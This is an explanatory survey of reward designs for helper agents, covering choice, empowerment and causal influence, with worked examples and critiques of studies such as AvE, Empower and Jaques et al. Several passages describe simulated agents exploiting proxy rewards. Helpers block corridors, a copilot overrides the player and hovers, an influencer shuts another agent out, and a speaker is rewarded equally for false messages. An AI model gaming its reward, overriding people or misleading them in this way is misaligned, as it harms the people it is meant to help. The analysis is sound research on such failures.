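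Immediate choice suits this game unusually well. When no chaser is near, a fleeing agent has little reason to prefer one direction to another, so its actions are hard to predict. When the chasers close in, only one direction may lead to safety, and a competent agent nearly always takes it. Low immediate choice is therefore a sign of danger, and a helper that raises immediate choice will tend to keep the chasers away, whether or not choice is what the recipient lacks. In the door game, by contrast, the recipient becomes more predictable when its prospects improve.

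The paper's most striking result is that the helpers trained on choice outperformed the supervised ones, but it warrants caution because the supervised helpers rarely got useful feedback. They received a large penalty when the chasers caught the recipient and otherwise learned nothing about how well they were guarding it. If the chasers caught the recipient twice in a hundred steps, the supervised helpers would have two informative rewards to learn from, while the choice reward changes with every move. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this is why their helpers did better.

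If they are right, the result reflects how often a reward gives feedback, not the merits of choice as a goal. A designer who knows that the recipient wants to escape could reward the helpers at every step for the distance between the recipient and the nearest chaser. The choice reward would have to beat such a baseline to show that it is better than knowing the goal. It does have a practical advantage, because nobody had to design it specifically for tag.

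The game was also easier than ordinary tag. Franzmeyer and colleagues slowed two of the three chasers and started the helpers near the recipient, so the helpers could protect it without first finding it or catching up with it. These changes do not make the comparison between helpers unfair if they all had the same conditions, but the results may not carry over to faster chasers or a larger arena.

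Freezing the chasers' policies probably made the helpers' task easier too. The chasers had learned to hunt in an arena without helpers. They could not see the helpers and were no longer learning, so they could not learn to go around them. Chasers that kept adapting might send one chaser to draw the helpers away, and the helpers would then need a policy that worked against opponents looking for its weaknesses.

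### Recipients that had already learned their part

In each of these games, the recipient already behaved in ways that made it easier to help. The foraging recipient had learned with a cooperative partner, so it went to the apples and acted as if someone would join it there. The helper had to adapt to these habits, which is easier than establishing them. An agent that had only foraged alone would never have collected an apple and might have had no reason to approach one, in which case a helper could not have learned from its behaviour where to stand.

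A recipient that is still learning also changes the helper's reward. In the door game, the recipient's immediate choice with the door open would fall as it learned what is on the other side. The helper's estimate of an open door's value would then be out of date, and the corrected estimate would be lower because the recipient had learned to use the door. This would affect discrete choice less, but in foraging and tag, where the recipients were most capable, the helpers learned from immediate choice.

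That measure also covers only the next step, and a short horizon was one of the two conditions under which the helper blocked the corridor in Dead End. Tag has no corridor leading to something the recipient wants, and the foraging agents need each other beside the apples, so neither game gave the helpers much chance to repeat that mistake. A foraging game with some of the apples in narrow passages would be a harder test, because the recipient has fewer moves in a passage than in the open. A helper rewarded for immediate choice might therefore earn more by standing at the entrance than by going in to help with the apple.

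## Helpers trained on another agent's empowerment

A reward for choice rises whenever the recipient's future becomes harder to predict, even if the recipient has no control over it. For example, suppose a floor throws the recipient onto one of four cells at random, whatever the recipient does. The recipient's discrete choice there is 4 and its entropic choice is 2 bits. In a room where it can walk to any of three cells, its entropic choice is at most 1.58 bits, so a helper with this reward would gain by pushing it onto the floor. A helper rewarded for empowerment would leave the recipient in the room, because its empowerment on the floor is zero: none of its actions makes any cell more likely.

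### What empowerment subtracts from choice

The maximum in the definition of empowerment runs over every probability distribution for the recipient's actions, known as a probing distribution. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead use the recipient's own policy as the probing distribution, which gives effective empowerment. The entropy of the later state is then the recipient's entropic choice, so effective empowerment is entropic choice minus the entropy that remains once the recipient's actions are known:

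$$I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid \pi_R, s_t) = EC^n(s_t) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n, \pi_R, s_t).$$

On the random floor both terms are 2 bits, so effective empowerment is 0. Suppose instead that the recipient picks each of the four cells equally often, but half the time it is moved to one of the four at random. It lands on the cell it picked with probability 0.625 and on each of the others with probability 0.125. The remaining entropy is 1.55 bits, so effective empowerment is 0.45 bits. Entropic choice is 2 bits whether the recipient is moved at random always, half the time or never.

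If each action has only one possible result, there is no remaining entropy to subtract, and effective empowerment equals entropic choice. It then has the same problem with a recipient that knows what it wants. In the earlier door example, the recipient heads straight for the apple once the door opens, and both measures fall from 1.58 to 0.34 bits. Empowerment itself rises from 1.58 to 2.58 bits, because it does not depend on what the recipient is likely to do. In a deterministic world, empowerment equals the logarithm of discrete choice, provided the recipient's policy never rules out an action.

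Over several steps, effective empowerment can also count the recipient's reactions to events as control over them. Suppose a lamp comes on or stays off at random, and the recipient raises its hand if it sees the light. The recipient's actions and the lamp's final state share one bit of information, though the recipient has no control over the lamp. The original definition avoids this by fixing all the actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information, which is zero for the lamp because it counts only how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next state based on everything that has already happened.

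The first learned helpers of this kind needed a simulator to estimate another agent's empowerment, but researchers have since found a way to do without one. Franzmeyer and colleagues object that the estimate requires a simulator, which is no longer always true.

### Companion characters and AvE

An early use of another agent's empowerment was in computer games. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton proposed companion characters that support a player. The companions planned their moves and did not learn. According to Du, Tiomkin and colleagues in *AvE* (2020), a companion's objective combined the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment, and the companion's influence over the player's state.

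The influence term has little to do with helping, since on its own it would reward a companion for shoving the player around. In 2017, Salge and Polani replaced it with the player's influence over the companion's state, which rewards the companion for responding to what the player does.

Du and colleagues turned the idea into a reward for a learning helper. They add the recipient's empowerment to whatever general reward the helper already has:

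$$R(s) = R_{\text{original}}(s) + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{recipient}}(s).$$

The original reward covers matters unrelated to the recipient's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient $c$ sets how much empowerment counts.

In the gridworld, a simulated person walks towards a goal, and the helper can move blocks that are too heavy for the person. The helper sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. It assumes the person can step into any free neighbouring cell. To score a position, the helper samples 1,000 trajectories in a simulator and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

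Counting end states doesn't work in a continuous environment, so Du and colleagues also propose a proxy that takes less computation, which is the variance of the final states of random trajectories. Variance and empowerment can rank recipients in opposite orders. With deterministic moves, a recipient that is equally likely to end up on either of two cells ten steps apart has 1 bit of empowerment, and its position has a variance of 25. If it is equally likely to end up on any of the eleven cells from one to the other, its empowerment rises to 3.46 bits but the variance falls to 10. The variance is also positive on the random floor, where the recipient controls nothing. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is low and about the same in every state.

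They compared these helpers with others that infer the goal from the person's steps. Either two blocks trapped the person in a corner, or four surrounded them in the centre. Each figure comes from 100 trials with random goals, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Helper | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
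| Infers goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers goal from all cells | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the helper was mistaken or unsure about the goal and put a block on top of it. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the helper learned nothing more about the goal. The empowerment helper didn't rely on a belief about the goal, and it would have gained by moving the block. But when the helper had a short and correct list of possible goals, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and faster.

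The result therefore depends on how likely the designer is to leave out the true goal. The test also favours empowerment, because a person boxed in on all sides needs more room whatever their goal is.

### Sharing the controls of a lander

Du and colleagues next tested the proxy with people in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The helper is a copilot that can override the player's commands. It receives the craft's position and motion but not the flags' location, and it stores the player's last 20 commands.

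The copilot's training reward depended on landing at the flags and included the empowerment proxy as a bonus with a coefficient of 0.001. The comparison copilot had the same reward without the bonus, so the experiment tests whether empowerment adds anything to a task reward, not whether it can replace one. The bonus is the variance of the craft's final position over ten random trajectories. Because the player and copilot steer the same craft, this doesn't isolate the player's control.

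With simulated players, the benefit depended on the kind of weakness the player had. A player that gave a wrong command 30 per cent of the time landed in 11.6 per cent of episodes alone, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the empowerment copilot. A player that repeated its previous command 85 per cent of the time landed in 11.9 per cent of episodes alone and about equally often with either copilot (38.4 and 37.3 per cent). These figures are for the best copilot found for each player.

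Twenty people then played 50 episodes with each copilot, in balanced order and without being told how the two differed. They landed 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.0001$). They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier, with an average of 6.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.55 for the ordinary copilot.

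The evidence that players had more control is weaker. They rated their control of the craft at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that the copilot steadied and slowed the craft but gave them less control over the side thrusters. Most players made good use of this combination, but it is odd to call it simply an increase in their control.

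When Du and colleagues set the coefficient too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The helper that blocked the corridor in the Dead End grid behaved similarly. A craft about to touch down has few places left to go, so the bonus falls as the player nears success. The small coefficient kept the bonus from outweighing the landing reward, and Du and colleagues could choose it because they knew the player wanted to land.

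### Learning effective empowerment from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, removed the need for a simulator by training the helper on effective empowerment. Yang and colleagues measure the information in a whole sequence of actions, but Myers and colleagues consider one action $a_t$ at a time and a state $s^+$ drawn at random from the recipient's future. The helper maximises

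$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

The number of steps from $s_t$ to $s^+$ follows a geometric distribution, so nearer states are more likely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average is about ten steps. Using this distribution removes the sharp cut-off of a fixed horizon, though the designer still has to choose $\gamma$.

To estimate the information, the method trains three neural networks that turn their inputs into vectors. The first, $\phi$, takes the current state, the helper's action $a_H$ and the recipient's action $a_R$. The second, $\phi'$, takes the same inputs without the recipient's action. The third, $\psi$, takes a later state. Training is contrastive: from a batch of recorded examples, the networks learn to match each situation with the state that actually followed it, and to tell that state apart from those that followed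 other situations. Once they have learned this well, the difference between two dot products gives the helper's reward:

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a_H,a_R)-\phi'(s,a_H)\big)^{\top}\psi(s^+) \approx \log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a_H,a_R)}{P(s^+\mid s,a_H)} + \text{constant}.$$

Suppose the recipient goes through a door 40 per cent of the time after stepping towards it, and 10 per cent of the time on average over all its actions. When it steps towards the door and later goes through, the ratio of these probabilities is 4, so the reward is 2 bits, leaving out the constant. On the random floor, each cell has a probability of 0.25 whichever action the recipient takes, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero.

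The method needs only a record of states and both agents' actions, which the helper collects by trial and error alongside the recipient. This partly answers the objection from Franzmeyer and colleagues, because the helper no longer needs a simulator. It must still observe the recipient's actions, which Myers and colleagues concede could be hard in practice.

The first tests used harder versions of the block-moving grid. With two blocks, the method eventually did about as well as AvE but took longer to learn. With five, seven and ten blocks, it earned the recipient much more reward than AvE, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. Helpers that inferred the recipient's goal or reward also failed on the harder grids. A helper that raised effective empowerment only on the current step did far worse than one that planned ahead with $\gamma = 0.9$.

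Myers and colleagues then turned to Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The recipient followed a fixed policy trained by imitation. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
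| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The most informative comparison is with the random helper, which ignored the recipient. AvE scored below it in every kitchen, and far below it in Cramped Room, while reward inference scored below it in two of the three. The gains over random movement were a solid 21, 40 and 32 per cent, but the table includes no supervised baseline trained on the recipient's actual reward, so it doesn't show how much better a helper could have done.

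In Coordination Ring, for example, the helper learned to wait for the recipient to put an onion in an empty pot and then add one itself, although another pot was nearly full. This gave the recipient's action more effect on what happened next. A helper trained to finish a dish as soon as possible might have filled the nearly full pot instead.

No real people took part. Myers and colleagues also note that a helper that can limit its own observations might exploit the empowerment estimate instead of helping. They leave open whom a helper should empower when several people share a space. This matters because Yang and colleagues found that a gain for one can come at another's expense.

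### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment sets a minimum for the reward the recipient earns. Let $J$ be that reward, averaged over the goals the recipient might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J, \qquad\text{so}\qquad J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

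Here $\beta$, the inverse of the temperature $\tau$, measures how reliably a Boltzmann-rational recipient takes its better actions. If effective empowerment is 0.01, measured with natural logarithms, the recipient's average reward is guaranteed to be at least 0.27 when $\beta = 1$, but only at least 0.027 when $\beta = 10$.

Raising effective empowerment raises this minimum but does not necessarily raise the reward itself. For example, a helper might carry the recipient straight to its goal and leave it no influence over where it went. The recipient's reward would then be high, but the theorem would guarantee none of it.

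The proof assumes that the recipient can eventually reach every state and that its possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Because of the first assumption, the direct effect of any one action fades over a very long horizon, and the state where the recipient ends up depends on its goal. An action then carries information about the distant future because it reveals which goal the recipient is pursuing. In that limit, effective empowerment measures what an action reveals about the recipient's goal more than the action's direct effect.

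Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction, that a recipient able to attain each of its candidate goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment. High empowerment doesn't guarantee that the recipient can attain those goals because, as noted earlier, its control may be over irrelevant details. The two results are compatible because Myers and colleagues assume that rewards are spread over every state, so no detail is irrelevant to all the goals. This assumption is hard to defend for a person who wants a few particular things.

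Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated random one-step environments that left out such counterexamples. They scored states by empowerment, by how well the recipient could attain its goals, and by how much its behaviour revealed about those goals. The scores were correlated, but their top-ranked states matched only about half the time. Empowerment may therefore be a useful guide for a helper that knows nothing else, but a poor basis for choosing between two good options.

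Some goals also require giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer places to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them.

### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to the user

Researchers have since applied empowerment to language models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses records of an agent's actions to estimate how much influence it has over its environment, but doesn't train a helper. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) does train one, and is the strongest study of a language-model helper so far because it includes both a realistic task and real users.

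The helper, called Empower, suggests how to continue a program. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion and then writes more code. Ellis and colleagues wanted the helper to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. They trained it on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems, with no record of what any user liked.

For each program, they picked a random point and asked a language model how likely the next stretch of text was, given only the code so far. They kept the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold $2^{-\eta}$ and trained the helper to produce it:

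$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta \,\}.$$

A token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.5. Their combined probability is 0.87 after three tokens and 0.43 after four. With $\eta = 0.32$, the threshold is 0.80, so the training example ends after the third token and leaves the fourth to the programmer. With $\eta = 4$, the threshold is 0.06, so the example continues past the fourth token.

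The quantity $-\log_2 \hat\pi$ is a single-sample estimate of the entropy of what the programmer will write next. This entropy is the same as immediate choice, the entropy of the recipient's next action, with a language model's predictions used in place of the recipient's policy. Ellis and colleagues show that this entropy is an upper bound on one-step effective empowerment. In the deterministic case, where nobody deletes the new token, the token remains in all later versions of the program, so the entropy equals the empowerment.

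The proxy therefore measures how hard the next piece of code is to predict, which need not match how much it matters. A programmer might name a variable `total`, `result` or `answer`, and the choice is hard to predict but doesn't affect what the program does. The choice between `<` and `<=` can decide whether the program works, but if the language model gives `<` a 95 per cent probability, the training method may treat it as boilerplate for the helper to fill in.

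Ellis and colleagues first tested the helper on 554 competitive programming problems, with a language model simulating the programmer. They trained three language models as helpers and used two as programmers. Their original abstract gives an average improvement of 192 per cent in problems solved over a helper fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Against the best alternative for each pairing of helper and programmer, their figures show gains of between 10 and 151 per cent. The smallest gain was a success rate of 21.8 per cent against 19.8, a difference about as large as the standard error of either figure. The abstract for the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the 192 per cent figure but keeps the main results with people.

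In these simulations, the helper's training data also came from the language model acting as the programmer it later assisted. The helper had therefore learned what was predictable for that particular programmer, an advantage it would not have with one it had not been trained on.

In the study with people, each of 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was Empower with $\eta = 4$, a much looser setting than in the simulations. The other was the same language model without the training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

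Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use Empower. The reported $p$-value of 0.015 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. Eleven said Empower's suggestions were more relevant, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.24$). Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's. But Empower made fewer suggestions, 208 per person compared with 333, so each person accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from the other assistant.

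Participants later deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion from Empower and 12.91 from the other assistant. But Empower's suggestions were also shorter, averaging 43.6 characters compared with 82.2. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22 per cent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 per cent from the other assistant. They may therefore have deleted fewer characters from Empower's suggestions because those suggestions were shorter, not because they were more useful.

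The preference for Empower could have the same explanation, since an assistant that interrupts and writes less may be more pleasant to use, however it decides when to stop. To test this, researchers would need to compare Empower with a helper that made equally few and equally short suggestions without estimating entropy. They would also need to report how many participants solved the problem with each assistant, because a programmer can enjoy making more of the decisions and still finish less of the program.

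## How influence over another agent's actions is measured and rewarded

An influencer, unlike a helper rewarded for empowerment, earns nothing unless another agent's behaviour changes. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL*, proposed the influence reward for agents that also have tasks of their own. In the version that Jaques and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2019, as in the first, each influencer's total reward is

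$$r = \alpha e + \beta c,$$

where $e$ is its task reward, $c$ is its influence reward, and the designer sets the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

### From an action to a reward

Let $a$ be the influencer's action and $b$ the influenced agent's action. Let $z$ be everything else that $b$ depends on, namely the influenced agent's current observation and its network's memory of earlier steps. In the basic variant, the influencer acts first, and the other agent receives $a$ as an input before choosing $b$. Its network then outputs the probabilities $p(b \mid a, z)$.

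The training program replaces $a$ with each action $a'$ that the influencer could have taken, keeps $z$ the same, and records how the other agent would have responded. It averages these responses, weighting each by the probability that the influencer would have taken that action:

$$p(b \mid z) = \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid z)\, p(b \mid a', z).$$

The influence reward is the KL divergence of the actual response from this average:

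$$c(a) = D_{KL}\big(p(b \mid a, z) \,\|\, p(b \mid z)\big).$$

If an agent influences several others, it receives the sum of the divergences as its reward for influence. An action that changes the behavior of four agents therefore receives four times the reward of an action that changes only one agent's behavior, if each agent's behavior changes by the same amount.

Suppose the influencer opens or shuts a door with equal probability. The other agent goes right with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is shut, so it goes right half the time overall. These are the same probabilities as for the recipient on the ice, so the influencer earns 0.53 bits whether it opens or shuts the door. If the other agent's apple is on the right, opening the door helps it and shutting the door hinders it, but the influence reward is the same.

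The weights determine how much the influencer will give up for influence. If operating the door means missing an apple worth one point and $\alpha = 1$, operating it once is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is above 1.88. Jaques and colleagues chose the weights by random search, and the best values of $\beta$ ranged from 0.146 to 4.825 across games and variants. A designer can compute the reward without knowing what the other agent wants, but must still find a suitable weight by trial.

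### Why the average reward is mutual information

To find the expected influence reward in a given situation, multiply each action's reward by the probability of that action and add up:

$$\sum_a p(a \mid z)\, c(a) = \sum_{a,b} p(a \mid z)\, p(b \mid a, z) \log \frac{p(b \mid a, z)}{p(b \mid z)}.$$

The product $p(a \mid z)\,p(b \mid a,z)$ is the joint probability $p(a,b \mid z)$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(a \mid z)$ gives

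$$\sum_{a,b} p(a,b \mid z) \log \frac{p(a,b \mid z)}{p(a \mid z)\,p(b \mid z)} = I(a; b \mid z),$$

which is the mutual information between the two agents' actions in that situation. For the door it is 0.53 bits: the 1 bit of uncertainty about the other agent's move, minus the 0.47 bits that remain once the door's position is known.

Given this subtraction, average influence increases if the other agent's responses vary more across the influencer's actions, or if its response to each action becomes more reliable. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) relates both to a definition of perfect control, in which one variable can produce every value of another and no other variation remains. The influencer therefore gains if the other agent becomes more obedient. For example, an agent that always went right when the door was open and left when it was shut would give the influencer the full 1 bit.

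Jaques and colleagues describe the reward as a kind of empowerment over another agent's actions, but say that whether training increases the mutual information depends on how learning unfolds. It does in the simple case where there is a single decision and the other agent's responses are fixed. With natural logarithms, slightly raising the probability of action $a$ changes the mutual information at a rate of $c(a) - 1$, where $c(a)$ is the influence reward for that action. The 1 is the same for every action, so it does not affect which actions should become more likely. An influencer that gradually shifts probability towards the actions with the highest influence reward therefore also raises the mutual information, and it stops when all the actions it still uses have the same influence reward. In the door example, this happens when it opens and shuts the door equally often. In the real games,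 the other agents are learning too and an action also affects later steps, so this result holds at best approximately.

Jaques and colleagues prefer to reward the influencer with the divergence for its specific action rather than with the mutual information. If the influencer received the mutual information at every step, it would get the same reward whichever action it took, and would find it harder to learn which of its actions had an effect.

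They also tried other measures and report that the results were robust to the choice. One was pointwise mutual information, $\log \big(p(b \mid a,z)/p(b \mid z)\big)$, which uses only the action the other agent actually took. If the influencer opens the door half the time, opening it earns 0.85 bits when the other agent goes right and −2.32 bits when it goes left. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.53 bits. Another was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and cannot exceed 1 bit. Opening the door earns 0.15 bits by this measure. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence is not the mutual information between the actions, so the proof above doesn't cover it. It nevertheless gave the best results for the basic variant in one of the two main games.

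### A habit of helping earns almost nothing

The averaged response depends on the influencer's own habits. Suppose it now opens the door 90 per cent of the time, while the other agent responds as before. On average the other agent goes right with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which is close to its response to an open door. The rewards are then very different:

$$c(\text{open}) = 0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.82} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.18} = 0.04 \text{ bits},$$

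$$c(\text{shut}) = 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.82} + 0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.18} = 1.79 \text{ bits}.$$

Opening the door helps the other agent as much as it did before, but an influencer that reliably opens it gets almost no influence reward. Shutting the door would earn it almost 50 times as much. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence reduces the larger reward but leaves nearly the same imbalance, with 0.01 bits for opening the door and 0.42 bits for shutting it.

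A task reward can sustain the habit of opening the door only if the influence weight $\beta$ is low enough. Suppose the influencer gets one point of task reward each time it opens the door and nothing for shutting it, with $\alpha = 1$. If $\beta$ is above 0.57, an influencer that opens the door 90 per cent of the time would gain by shutting it more often. If $\beta = 1$, the two actions become equally rewarding when it opens the door about three times in four, so the influence reward would still lead it to shut the other agent out about a quarter of the time, despite the task reward for helping.

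*Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) identifies the same problem in measuring communication. It imagines a speaker that almost always says $u$ and a listener that repeats whatever it hears. If the speaker says $u$ 99 per cent of the time, the mutual information between message and reply is only 0.08 bits, though the speaker completely determines the reply. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore draw the alternative messages uniformly, regardless of how often the speaker uses each one. Each message then has an influence of 1 bit.

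They tested this measure, which they call message effect, in a game where one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools. The agents exchange symbols until one of them picks a tool, and they score if it is the better tool for the fruit. Among agents without memory, the fruit player's average effect on the tool player was 0.13 without communication and 5.0 with it. The difference is clear, but 5.0 is too high to take literally, because with ten possible messages an exact uniform average cannot exceed $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. The figure is probably too high because they estimated the average from ten random messages, which often did not include the one actually sent.

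Bouchacourt and Baroni measured influence but did not reward it. If a designer weighted the alternative actions equally in the door example, opening and shutting would each earn 0.53 bits whatever the influencer's habits. This would remove the incentive to break a helpful habit, but the reward would still not distinguish helping from hindering. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses a uniform action distribution, to detect whether an agent controls an object. Any policy that gives every action some probability, including a uniform one, will reveal whether the agent's actions affect the object.

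The size of the influence depends on how the designer divides up the actions. Suppose the influencer has five actions, of which four leave the door open and one shuts it. If the alternatives are weighted equally, each action that leaves the door open earns 0.12 bits, and the one that shuts it earns 1.32. Leaving the door open earns little because the designer listed more ways to do it.

### What the comparison must hold fixed

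If an apple appears and two agents both walk towards it, their actions are correlated, though neither may be reacting to the other. Rewarding correlation would mean rewarding them for reacting to the same apple. In the counterfactual comparison, the program changes the influencer's action, but the other agent still sees the apple. If that agent would have walked to the apple anyway, the influence is zero.

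This works only if $z$ includes everything that could link the two actions through a common cause. In the basic variant, Jaques and colleagues include both the influenced agent's current view and its memory, since the agent might be reacting to something it saw earlier. This is possible because they built the network and can store all its inputs at every step. They can also compute the response to any alternative action directly from the network instead of estimating it from past behaviour. However, the training program needs access to the other agent's policy, which would be unrealistic for, say, cars from competing manufacturers.

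Two agents cannot each base their action on the other's in the same step, because neither could choose first. Jaques and colleagues therefore divide the agents into influencers, which act first, and influenced agents, which see those actions before choosing. An influenced agent cannot influence an influencer in return. With five agents, there can be one to four influencers, and the best settings used one in one game and three in the other. In the game with one influencer, the best setting also gave the influence reward to the influenced agents, so they had a direct incentive to respond.

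The comparison covers only the other agent's choice in the same step, so delayed effects are not rewarded. If an influencer unlocks a gate that the other agent reaches ten steps later, the reward for unlocking it does not include the other agent's change of route. The influencer is not rewarded for the unlocking later either, because when the other agent goes through the gate, the program compares only the actions available to the influencer at that moment. *MAGIC* (2026) extends the comparison over several steps. It starts alternative branches from the same state and the same actions by the other agents, then compares the teammates' later states.

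Measuring states also changes what counts as influence. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent for its effect on another agent's next state. If one agent can open or shut a door and the other walks right either way, the first has no influence on the other's action but determines whether it gets through. The reward from Jaques and colleagues would be zero here, while a reward for influence on states would count that effect.

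### Influence through messages

In the second variant, each agent also sends a symbol at every step, and all the other agents see it at the next step. The network has separate outputs for acting and communicating. Jaques and colleagues train the acting policy only on the task reward and the communication policy on a combination of the task and influence rewards. The influence reward depends on how the listener's next action after the actual message differs from its average response to the messages the speaker could have sent. In one game, the best setting trained the communication policy on the influence reward alone.

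The one-step delay removes the need for a fixed order of moves, and every agent can influence every other. The program still needs access to the listener's network. Bouchacourt and Baroni write that a causal comparison in their own game must hold fixed the listener's private input, its memory before the message arrives and the speaker's decision to continue the game. When several agents speak at once, the comparison must also hold the other messages fixed, or the program could credit one speaker with another's effect.

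In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) show why it is important to change the message and check the listener's response. They trained pairs of agents on games in which each player picks an action and receives a payoff from a table that is randomly generated every round. The agents could exchange messages before acting. In games with two actions each, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. But when Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, the figure was still 0.198. The messages were related to the speaker's actions because one network produced both. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028.

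Changing the message had almost no effect on the listener's action probabilities in 89 per cent of the two-action games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-action games, which showed that listeners were mostly ignoring the messages.

Averaging over situations can cause the opposite error. Lowe and colleagues describe a speaker that always truthfully announces its move and a listener that always picks the best reply. The payoffs are random, so the best reply to a given announcement varies from game to game. Across many games, message and reply appear unrelated, even though the listener relies on the message every time. The influence reward avoids this error by making the comparison within a single situation.

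Jaques and colleagues expect influential messages to be helpful, since a listener is free to ignore any message that doesn't help it earn reward. This argument is weaker for doors, because an agent can't ignore a closed one. Even for messages, it holds only on average. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the speaker names the correct side four times in five. A listener that follows this advice finds the apple 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, so it has good reason to keep following it, and the speaker gets as much influence reward for its false messages as for its true ones.

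Repeated contact limits how much a speaker misleads, because one that does so too often loses its influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents that meet only once may have no such incentive to be reliable.

### Influence estimated from a learned model

The third variant does not need access to other agents' networks. Each agent has an additional network, called a model of other agents, which learns to predict what every other agent will do next. Its inputs include the agent's own view and all the agents' current actions. Training compares its predictions with what the others did. To calculate its influence, the agent replaces its own action in the model's input with each alternative and compares the predicted responses.

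Every agent can again influence every other. Agents must see each other's actions, but they don't need to know each other's policies or rewards. The model must also predict more than the other agent's choice, because the influencer's action may change the environment and, through it, what the other agent sees. *CARGO* (2026) makes a similar comparison for cooperative driving. It predicts how another vehicle would respond to different actions while holding that vehicle's observation and an inferred context fixed. It then combines this influence with the benefit to the team.

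The causal argument also changes, because the influencer cannot see the other agent's memory. It now depends on whether anything that affected the influencer's action could also affect the other agent's next action. Jaques and colleagues argue that holding the influencer's own view fixed is enough to rule this out, and they also give the model the influencer's memory and the other agent's current action. The memory may matter more than their diagram of two consecutive steps suggests, because if both agents remember a danger that is now out of sight, they may turn back together without either influencing the other.

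Even with the right inputs, the model can be wrong about actions that are rare in its training data. Suppose an influencer shuts a door only when a pursuer is in sight, and the other agent turns left because of the pursuer. The data contains no examples of the door being shut without a pursuer in sight, so the model cannot separate the door's effect from the pursuer's. If it attributes the turn to the door, the influencer is rewarded for an effect it did not have. Occasional random actions by the influencer help because they add examples of the door being shut when no pursuer is in sight.

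An inaccurate model can also make the measured influence too low. In the original door example, suppose the model correctly predicts the other agent's response to an open door but gives equal odds of it going either way when the door is shut. The influencer would then get 0.17 bits for opening the door and 0.13 for shutting it, instead of 0.53 for each.

To reduce such errors, Jaques and colleagues give the influence reward only when the influencer can see the other agent, because predictions are more accurate then. In the other two variants, an agent could earn the reward by influencing agents it could not see. The researchers recognise that the restriction may encourage agents to stay close together, but consider this reasonable because people also seek company. The restriction could still hurt performance on a task that requires agents to spread out. For example, an influencer that sends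 its partner to a distant apple stops earning the reward once the partner is out of sight, but could continue to earn it by keeping the partner nearby.

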